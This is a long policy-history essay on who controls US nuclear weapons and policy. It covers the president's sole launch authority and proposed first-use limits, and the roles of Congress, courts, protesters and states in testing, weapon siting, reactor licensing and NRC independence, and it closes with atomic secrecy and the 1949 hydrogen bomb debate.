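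Richard Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, and many advisers considered him unstable, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). In the summer of 1974 he told reporters that he could pick up a telephone in his office and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. The wording varies between accounts, but the claim was broadly accurate. Congress, the courts and the press did hold Nixon to account, and he resigned that August. But until then, as an *Atlantic* article carried by Magzter points out, he alone controlled the power to launch nuclear weapons.

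Elections are also a slow check on this power. Voters rejected Donald Trump in November 2020, but he kept his full authority to order a strike until his term ended the following January. Fear of losing an election does not restrain a second-term president, who cannot run again.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment provides a quicker remedy. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice-president takes over at once. But an opinion article in Common Dreams objects that the president appoints the cabinet and could dismiss its members before they acted. The amendment might work against a president who was visibly ill for days, but it is unlikely to help if the president seems well enough until he starts to order a strike.

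### Does deterrence need one person to decide?

The second reply is that an enemy must expect a fast response. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the 2017 hearing that Russia could still launch a massive attack at short notice, even if it did not intend to, and that the United States had to deter that capability. He warned that changes to the system could confuse the forces at a critical moment. Peter Feaver, the political scientist who distinguished assertive from delegative control, also testified that the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time to think, but he urged great caution in legislating. Requiring a cabinet member to approve an order, for example, might unconstitutionally take power from the president.

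The Globe Post reported that senators and witnesses at the hearing agreed that the president could act alone against an attack that was under way or imminent. But Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, thought nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a worsening conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, and that a president would then have time to consult Congress. Cardin's point is close to van Buuren's about first strikes, and Kehler's argument about a surprise attack does not rebut it.

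Even retaliation may not have to be immediate. Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive an initial attack and retaliate. A president can therefore wait to find out whether a warning is real, but if it is, the missiles will land before the president responds. Blair (2020) went further in *Loose cannons* and wanted to remove both first use and launch on warning from the president's options.

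A better argument for letting the president alone decide on first use concerns allies rather than speed. Dumbacher explains that countries that rely on American protection want the United States to be willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that does them extreme damage. If Congress had to approve first use, an enemy might doubt the threat, and an ally might decide to build its own bomb. The strength of this argument depends on whether the threat of first use deters anyone whom American conventional forces and nuclear retaliation would not, which is very hard to establish.

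The 2017 Senate hearing was the first since 1976 in which either chamber's foreign affairs committee specifically examined the president's authority to order a nuclear strike, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Statement at Hearing*. The earlier hearings took place in the House less than two years after Nixon resigned. Trump's threats against North Korea prompted the 2017 hearing, although Corker said it was "not specific to anybody", as Lincoln Daily News' *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority* reported. Senator Chris Murphy said that he and others feared Trump was unstable enough to order a strike against the national interest. Reif (2017), in *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, reported that all three witnesses nevertheless urged Congress to be careful about changing the procedures. Legislators publicly questioned the president's power in both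 sets of hearings, but neither set changed it.

### Would officers refuse?

Kehler also told the senators that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that officers must question an illegal nuclear order and ultimately refuse it. To be legal, a strike must serve a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. An order to destroy a city out of anger would probably fail all three requirements.

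Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but it covers less than it seems to. A legal order can still be disastrous. Lawyers have already approved the options in the black book, so an officer who receives an order for one of them has reason to presume it is lawful. Whether it remains lawful depends on the circumstances in which the president chooses it, and the people lower down the chain of command know least about those. A crew in a missile launch centre sees a short coded message that establishes where the order came from but doesn't include the president's reasons for giving it.

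Refusal at that level might not stop a launch. Five crews control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and two are normally enough to fire them, so the other three could refuse without effect. On a submarine, where a launch reportedly requires four people, one officer's refusal might have more effect. Objections are most useful at the decision conference, where senior officers can speak to the president. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal.

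Senior officials have twice tried to make such a conversation more likely. In 1974 James Schlesinger, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, reportedly asked military officers to check with him before carrying out a launch order from the president. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly told senior officers to make sure he was involved in any launch. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) describes both men's actions as "quasi-legal means" of getting around the president's authority.

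Milley described a more modest role in a memorandum to Congress that September. He wrote that the chairman was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command, and that he would join the decision conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". Reminding officers to include him would have been consistent with the procedure, but telling them to wait for his approval would have meant claiming a veto that no law gave him.

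Neither president is known to have given an order, so nobody can say whether these precautions would have worked. The precautions are a problem for anyone who defends sole authority as civilian control. Schlesinger was at least a civilian confirmed by the Senate, but Milley was a serving general. If he had blocked an order, he might have saved millions of lives, but a soldier would have decided about the use of nuclear weapons, which Truman had set out to prevent. The public could not have judged Milley's precaution at the time because it learned of it only months later.

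### First-use bills and the war with Iran

Some members of Congress have tried to replace such improvisation with a law. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act several times since 2017. It would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. The latest version, introduced in January 2025, is H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate. Common Dreams reported that it had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, and that it had gone to committee without a hearing. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A milder bill, H.R. 8902, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress, but not to get its consent, before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

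Dumbacher thought bills of this kind were unlikely to advance, given current politics. Public opinion is not the main obstacle. In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, which Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. But people who are uncomfortable with the rule do not necessarily base their votes on it, and few members of Congress risk their seats by keeping the rule.

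The war with Iran made the question more urgent. The United States began its strikes on 28 February 2026, and on 7 April Trump wrote that "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again." The sentence did not mention nuclear weapons, and no nuclear strike followed. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in June that the risk of a president ordering a nuclear strike had never been greater.

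Such judgements about a president's state of mind are hard to verify from a distance, and Trump had earlier told the UN General Assembly that "we just can't ever use them". But Andreasen and Lake also made an argument that does not depend on them. The war, which they thought was badly conceived, had required advance planning by many civilian and military officials, while a nuclear strike on the same country would have required only one person and a few minutes. They doubted that a disobedient officer could stop a determined president, who could replace anyone who refused.

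One proposal would have Congress require the president to consult its leaders before using nuclear weapons first, except in a declared war or to defeat a truly imminent nuclear attack. The president could still order the strike over their objections. The Markey–Lieu bill would go further by requiring Congress to authorise a first strike. It could also make it easier for officers to refuse an order, because a first strike without that authorisation would be clearly illegal, whereas at present they would have to argue about necessity and proportionality. A president might still insist that the law was unconstitutional, and the officers in the decision conference would then have to choose between the president and Congress before any court could rule.

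## How far could Congress, courts and voters change nuclear policy?

Congress has no part in an order to use nuclear weapons, but it pays for them and writes the laws on reactors. For thirty years it did most of this through one committee. The public had little influence until the late 1950s, when radioactive fallout from weapons tests gave people a reason to object. Since then, protesters, courts and state governments have helped change where the government puts weapons, how it tests them and what reactor builders must prove. They have had far less effect on plans for using the weapons.

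### A committee with unusual powers

Arms Control Today recounts that General Groves refused to give Congress classified information about the bomb during the debate over the 1946 Act. The Act gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) a legal right to such information from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in 1954 Congress extended that right to the atomic work of the Pentagon and every other agency. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which examines the JCAE as a possible model for overseeing intelligence, describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. House and Senate committees normally handle a bill separately, and a conference settles the differences. The JCAE wrote one bill for both houses, and if they still disagreed, its members made up the conference. It had about twenty staff when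 the law limited most committees to ten.

Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) could not match its knowledge of nuclear matters. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the JCAE in 1971.

The committee could also intervene before the AEC acted. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions, such as sharing secret data with other countries, to the committee and wait thirty days before carrying them out. The committee rarely had to block anything, because the AEC usually consulted it first. In 1960 Craig Hosmer of California, a member of the committee, complained that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which matters each body decided.

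The committee mostly used this power to get more weapons and reactors. It was fairly passive until late 1949, but then pressed a cautious AEC to expand. A political scientist quoted by the Congressional Research Service reported that people credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with nearly all of the civilian power programme. The committee ignored the president's budget ceilings, and from 1957 it used legislation to start projects that the administration opposed.

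The dispute over the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit is the best evidence that the JCAE could also criticize the AEC. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers doubted that anyone yet knew enough to operate the reactor safely. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, at first kept their report from the JCAE, and the AEC granted a construction permit. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the JCAE, objected strongly. In 1957 Congress made the advisers a permanent statutory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and required the AEC to publish the advisers' reports and hold public hearings on reactor permits. Trade unions sued to stop the reactor, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, and part of the core melted in 1966.

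The same 1957 law, the Price–Anderson Act, capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, because companies would not build reactors without a limit. The government would pay $500 million of that, and the industry and its insurers would pay the rest. Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, for whom the law was named, both belonged to the JCAE. They opened reactor safety to more public scrutiny while ensuring that the reactors went ahead.

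The JCAE both oversaw and promoted nuclear policy, but it was much better at asking whether the AEC was doing enough than whether the AEC should be doing the work at all. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, called it probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. They also found that it settled many important questions by negotiating with the executive instead of through public debate. Other members of Congress had only one bill to accept or reject, and few knew enough to challenge it. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee may have been modeled on the wartime arrangement with a few congressional leaders. It was larger and had legal powers, but Congress as a whole still took most nuclear policy on trust.

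Some politicians, including Senator Mike Mansfield, thought this was an advantage. Mansfield wanted a similar committee for intelligence. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* summarises his argument that the public had confidence in the AEC because trusted members of both houses knew what it was doing, and that the committee spared the agency sporadic investigations. The second benefit went mainly to the AEC. Sporadic investigations by people with no stake in a programme are one way a legislature finds out what its specialists have missed.

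By the early 1970s members of other committees were worried about reactor safety, and some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) shared their doubts. Symington said he was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had inside the committee. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the JCAE a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of most of its power in January 1977, and Congress voted to abolish it that August. The law received approval on 20 September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" survived. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the Secretary of Energy and the reactor regulator must inform every committee with jurisdiction. Promoters of nuclear power could no longer rely on a single friendly committee,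 but no later committee knew the subject as well.

### Fallout and the test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and they may come down thousands of miles away. One of them, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to worry about testing. The Atomic Energy Commission reassured Americans while withholding some of its fallout data. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 women in dozens of American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest.

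Voters had a chance to back a test ban in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower beat him easily but suspended testing two years later, as did the Soviet Union. The Soviet government resumed tests in September 1961 and the United States followed. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

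The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened both governments. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections on Soviet territory, which he had previously refused. A ban on underground tests seemed to need inspections because instruments could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. Khrushchev would allow two or three, but Kennedy wanted more. The negotiators eventually removed the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. On 25 July 1963, after twelve days of talks, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

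Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* states that public concern about fallout created enough pressure to force the negotiations. This is plausible, but the timing alone cannot establish it. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive record other American concerns, including pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the danger that more countries would get the bomb. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed those that mostly did not. Public fear would explain these terms, but so would a failure to agree on inspections.

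By the summer of 1963 President Kennedy was leading public opinion more than following it. The JFK Library credits him with winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate". He also promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the test ban treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed (Real Time 1960s, *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which met the protesters' most urgent demand. But it did not slow weapons development, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

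A better-documented example of public control came in 1992, when Congress stopped underground nuclear testing for nine months and strictly limited any tests after that. The end of the Cold War made the vote possible, but Congress's influence is clear because President George H. W. Bush opposed the restriction. He signed it because Congress had attached it to a spending bill he wanted. Bill Clinton extended the pause the following year.

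### Anti-missile sites near cities

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. The Army planned to put several sites near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. People who had shown little interest in nuclear strategy objected to having nuclear warheads near their homes. In January 1969 an Army meeting in Reading, a suburb of Boston, drew a large and mostly hostile crowd. Members of Congress from the affected areas began to ask questions, and in February Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, suspended construction. In March President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment but would first defend missile fields in North Dakota and Montana.

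This is fairly strong evidence of local influence, because the administration moved the sites away from the protesters within weeks. But it also had a military reason to move them, since retaliatory missiles were easier to protect than cities, where a single failure could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

The argument then moved to whether the country needed the system at all. In the spring of 1969, physicists who had long worked on weapons told Senate committees that an enemy could overwhelm the interceptors or confuse them with decoys. Other experts disagreed, so senators had to judge a technical dispute in public. Dahl had doubted that outsiders could take part in such choices. The senators did take part, but they relied on scientists who had learned the subject in secret programmes and were now free to criticise the government.

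On 6 August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, to bar spending on Safeguard. Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted against it, though a tie would have defeated it anyway. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, lost 51–49. Safeguard survived, but its opponents had shown that a president could no longer assume that Congress would approve a major nuclear weapon.

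A 1972 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two anti-missile sites each. Nixon argued that Safeguard had given him something to bargain with. Opponents could say that the narrow vote had made a larger system politically impossible, and both claims may be right. The Army finished only the North Dakota site, after the programme had cost about $6 billion. The House voted to shut it down in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational, and the Army closed it within months.

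### The MX missile in Utah and Nevada

The MX was a large land-based missile with ten warheads. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 of them secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Soviet planners would not know which shelters held missiles, so they would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all 200. The plan required thousands of miles of new roads, a great deal of water and an enormous workforce in a thinly populated region.

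Ranchers, environmentalists and the Western Shoshone, who claimed much of the land, joined forces against the plan. Federal law required the Air Force to publish a study of the environmental effects and invite comments, which gave opponents information and an official way to object. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church, to which most people in Utah belonged, came out against the plan. The region also had influence with the new president, Ronald Reagan, through Paul Laxalt, a Republican senator from Nevada who was one of his closest political friends.

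Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October 1981. Opponents had probably made the plan much more politically damaging for him, but he had criticised it during his campaign, and his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, disliked it too. The administration said it objected on military grounds, because the Soviet Union could add warheads as fast as the United States could build shelters. It is therefore hard to tell whether a more popular plan would have survived.

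The local victory did not stop the MX missile. Reagan still wanted 100 and proposed putting the first into existing silos. Congress did more to limit the number. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 against money to produce the first missiles. It relented the following year, but in 1985 Congress capped the force at 50. The Air Force put all 50 in old silos in Wyoming, although the vulnerability of those silos had been the main reason for proposing the shelters.

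### The freeze movement

The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980 with a short proposal by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg, who asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons under a verified agreement. Voters could understand the proposal without knowing the differences between missiles. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in support in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and passed in all but Arizona. It won about 52 per cent of the vote in California, the largest of the ten.

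The state votes on a nuclear freeze were not binding, since a state cannot make agreements with the Soviet Union, but they did influence Congress. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After the November elections brought in more Democrats, it passed a weaker version in May 1983 by 278 to 149. That vote was partly symbolic, because House members released money for the MX missile later the same month. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

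Historians still disagree about whether the movement changed Reagan's nuclear policy. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the campaign against the bomb, gives protesters much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. Reagan proposed large cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, as the movement was growing, and by January 1984 his language about the Soviet Union was more conciliatory. Paul Lettow, in a study of Reagan's nuclear policy, emphasises that the president had hated nuclear weapons for years and wanted to abolish them, which would mean the protests mattered much less. Reagan signed his main arms treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, in 1987, after the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. Voters did not punish Reagan in 1984, when he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

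Most of the case for the movement's influence on Reagan therefore rests on timing. The link is clearer in the bargain over the MX missile. In the spring of 1983, moderate House Democrats, who needed to show their voters some progress on arms control, offered to support the missile if Reagan made his negotiating position more flexible. He promised this in writing and revised the position in June. This was a strange success for a movement that wanted fewer weapons, because public pressure helped produce a new American offer but also made it easier for legislators to vote for the missile.

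### Reactors in court

Opponents of a reactor had an advantage over opponents of a war plan, because a reactor could not be built without a public licence. In the late 1960s a Maryland utility began building a power station at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, that would discharge warm water into the bay. The AEC examined the danger from radiation but said it had no authority over the effects of heat. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, changed this by requiring every federal agency to weigh environmental damage before a major decision. The AEC responded with rules that let its licensing boards ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them, and leave water pollution to other agencies.

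Local residents and environmental groups sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over how it applied the National Environmental Policy Act. In July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC*, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had to consider the environment at every stage of licensing, whether or not anyone objected, and to weigh the environmental harm against the benefits itself. James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman a few weeks later, decided not to appeal. The AEC rewrote its rules, and licensing almost stopped for more than a year while its staff reviewed dozens of reactors again. Schlesinger told nuclear companies that the agency would no longer solve their problems.

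Cause and effect are unusually clear here, because the agency changed its procedure on a court's order. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors still opened, in 1975 and 1977. In 1978 the Supreme Court limited judges' power over regulators, ruling in a case about the Vermont Yankee plant that judges could not invent extra procedures for a regulator to follow. It said that Congress and the states should decide whether to have nuclear power at all.

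The AEC both promoted nuclear power and judged whether it was safe. Congress had already dealt with this conflict in 1974 by abolishing the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while another agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons manufacture. Critics had asked for such a split, though it also suited officials who wanted one agency for all kinds of energy after the 1973 oil crisis.

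A state could block new reactors, as California did in June 1976. Its legislature barred them until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most dangerous waste permanently. Legislators acted just before a public vote on a stricter measure, Proposition 15, and the threat of that measure probably helped the law pass. About two-thirds of voters rejected Proposition 15.

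Two utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act left such decisions to the federal government. In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission*. The Court held that only federal regulators could decide whether a reactor was safe from radiation, but that states had always decided what power stations they needed and could afford. California said that without a place for the waste, a reactor might have to shut down and leave customers to cover the cost. The Court accepted this economic reason and did not examine whether legislators had another motive. A state could therefore refuse all new reactors, provided its stated reason was not radiation safety.

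Juries also gained some influence. Karen Silkwood, a union activist who worked at the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974 and died in a car crash soon afterwards. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar such awards under state law. The two sides later settled for much less.

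Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but this is poor evidence of what opponents achieved. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were very high and construction costs had soared. Lawsuits and stricter rules added to delays and made some reactors more expensive, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but many reactors would have been bad investments anyway.

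### The regulator's independence since 2025

Congress gave the NRC five commissioners from both parties, with five-year terms and the same legal protection from dismissal that AEC members had had. Writing for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the commission was never wholly independent, since Congress and other agencies had always supervised parts of its work. But the White House had not normally edited the commission's safety rules.

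The White House gained more control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025. In February an executive order required independent agencies to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House, and by May the NRC had to send new reactor safety rules there for review and possible changes, according to NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025). Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, called it "the end of the independence of the agency". On 23 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and faster licensing. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029.

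A year later the Supreme Court removed most of the legal protection for such officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the only possible exception left is for agencies that exercise no executive power. The NRC issues licences and enforces its own rules, so it would have difficulty qualifying. The case did not concern the NRC's protection, but Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in her dissent, named it among the agencies likely to come under the president's control.

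The NRC has also been rewriting its rules. It had long required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when already below the legal limit. The executive order directed the NRC to reconsider this principle. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the NRC left the phrase out of a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which it approved in March 2026. Builders who choose that route must still control radioactive releases and meet the general standards.

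Other changes affect the outside checks that earlier disputes had produced. Since April 2026, more routine decisions have needed no individual environmental assessment, a change the NRC proposed in 2024, before Trump returned to office. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence, starting with cases announced from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the NRC dropped two proposals that would have made such challenges harder, including limits on people who appear without a lawyer. On 17 November the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of the safety advisers whom Congress had made permanent after the Fermi dispute. They would no longer automatically review reactor licence renewals or regularly review safety research. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member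 Minimum*, the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

Supporters of these changes can argue on democratic grounds that unelected NRC commissioners could frustrate a policy that voters had chosen. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials whom the president can remove are accountable to him, and that he is accountable to the people. Congress also wanted the NRC to move faster, and in 2024 it passed a bipartisan law to speed up new reactors.

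The Trump administration wants many more reactors and now supervises the people who decide whether they are safe. Congress broke up the AEC to end that kind of conflict. A president is accountable for thousands of other decisions too, so an election is a poor way for people near one power station to challenge its cooling system. Any effect on safety can't be measured yet, because serious accidents are rare and new reactors take years to build. Staff losses are easier to see. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told senators in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

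### Why influence stopped short of war plans

Outsiders had the most influence when the government had to take a public step, such as choosing a site, passing a budget or granting a licence. The table compares the main cases and the strength of the evidence that outside pressure caused the change.

| Subject | What changed | Evidence of outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile sites (1969) | The first sites moved from cities to missile fields | Strong, though there was also a military reason |
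| MX shelters (1981) | Reagan cancelled the shelters but kept the missile | Mixed, because he already disliked the plan |
| MX numbers (1985) | Congress capped the force at 50 instead of 100 | Strong for Congress, weaker for voters |
| Open-air tests (1963) | A treaty banned them | Mostly correlation, with several other causes |
| Underground tests (1992) | Congress suspended them | Strong for Congress, which overrode the president's wishes |
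| Freeze (1982–83) | Reagan made his negotiating position more flexible | Mostly correlation, except for the MX bargain |
| Reactor licensing (1971) | The AEC had to weigh environmental damage | Strong, because a court ordered it |
| Use of weapons | No law limits the president's authority | Hearings and bills have had no visible effect |

Plans for using nuclear weapons do not go through a public process. The government keeps targets secret, there is no local site for residents to contest, and Congress does not vote on the plans. Congress can narrow the president's options by refusing to fund a missile, but it has no formal say in where the missiles it funds are aimed.

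Courts were also much less willing to interfere with weapons than with power stations, even under the same environmental law. In November 1971, less than four months after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, environmental groups asked the Supreme Court to stop a huge underground test on Amchitka Island in Alaska. They argued that the AEC had left experts' warnings out of its environmental study. The justices refused by four votes to three, and the AEC set off the bomb the same day. In 1981 residents of Hawaii wanted the Navy to publish a study of the risks of storing nuclear weapons at a new depot on Oahu. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it would keep any there, which left the residents without the evidence they needed for their case, and the Supreme Court ruled that the matter was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

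Congress has stronger tools than the courts, but members have to agree to use them. War on the Rocks reported that in 2026 the Senate failed to pass a procedural resolution challenging President Trump's power to wage war on Iran. Members had months to debate that war, and a majority in either chamber could have gone on record against it, but they might have less than an hour to debate a nuclear strike.

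## What did secrecy keep from the public?

Secrecy helped keep war plans out of reach of courts and legislators. Officials also used it to withhold facts about experiments on hospital patients, the health risks of nuclear testing and the decision to build a far more powerful bomb. Some of these facts came out within weeks, while others took half a century.

### Secret from birth

Most classified information in the United States becomes secret only after an official judges that releasing it would harm national security, under executive orders that date back to 1940. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate system for nuclear information, as the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information explains. Information in this category, called Restricted Data, is secret without any such judgment. Specialists call it "born classified", and officials can only decide whether to release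 it.

Information can be Restricted Data no matter who produces it. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that a person without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The law does not forbid private research, but it forbids passing the results to anyone not authorized to receive them. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that Congress had apparently meant to cover private work, and suggested amending the Atomic Energy Act to make this clear. The House Government Operations Committee found in 1980 that no such amendment had followed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and all four did. Since 1998 only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can rule that privately produced information is Restricted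 Data. The first such ruling, in June 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Congress loosened the system in 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build power reactors. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release information only if publication would not "adversely affect" the country's security. The new law allowed publication unless it would create "undue risk", so officials could accept a small danger for a large benefit. The AEC also had to keep reviewing what it could release, and it began giving companies permits to see secret reactor data. Information about the military use of weapons, such as their number and location, could move to a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this category is still secret, but people with ordinary military clearances can see it.

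The House committee considered the rules on Restricted Data "essentially unchanged" by the 1954 Act, while Quist thinks the combined effect of the changes was substantial. The definition stayed almost the same but the AEC released much more, so both views are defensible. Companies and friendly governments benefited first. Congress added "public understanding" to the official reasons for spreading atomic information, but a citizen still had no way to force the release of a particular fact.

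### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The physicist Edward Teller, the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss and leading members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In this design, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, up to what an aircraft or ship could carry.

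The AEC's General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of nine scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members who attended would endorse an all-out programme. They were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general, since the same report asked for more fissionable material and for bombs suited to the battlefield. They thought the Super had a better than even chance of working within five years. It would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. (The area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy destroys a hundred times as much ground.)

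In October 1949, six of eight advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that few military targets were large enough to need such a weapon, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one first, they thought, the existing American stockpile of atomic bombs could still deter its use. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to hold back only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test even without inspectors.

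The advisers also wanted the public to be informed, and asked the AEC to declassify enough for an official statement that would name deuterium as the fuel and describe the destruction, but not explain how to ignite it. Lilienthal's memorandum to Truman (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, records that on 9 November the five AEC commissioners split three to two against building the bomb for the time being. But all five, including Strauss, told the president that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They said the general principles were so well known that discussing them would reveal no secrets. They warned that unless Truman stated the facts, people would argue from leaks and inflammatory guesses.

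One leak had already happened on 1 November, during a televised debate about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. Edwin Johnson, the Colorado senator who had co-sponsored the Army's atomic bill in 1945 and now sat on the JCAE, argued that there was not. Asked why the United States should keep its reactor research secret now that the Soviets had the bomb, he replied that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that this was the big secret they longed to tell. Wellerstein (2021), who read the surviving transcript, thinks in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* that Johnson was rambling to win an argument rather than leaking on purpose. Few people noticed the remark until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November.

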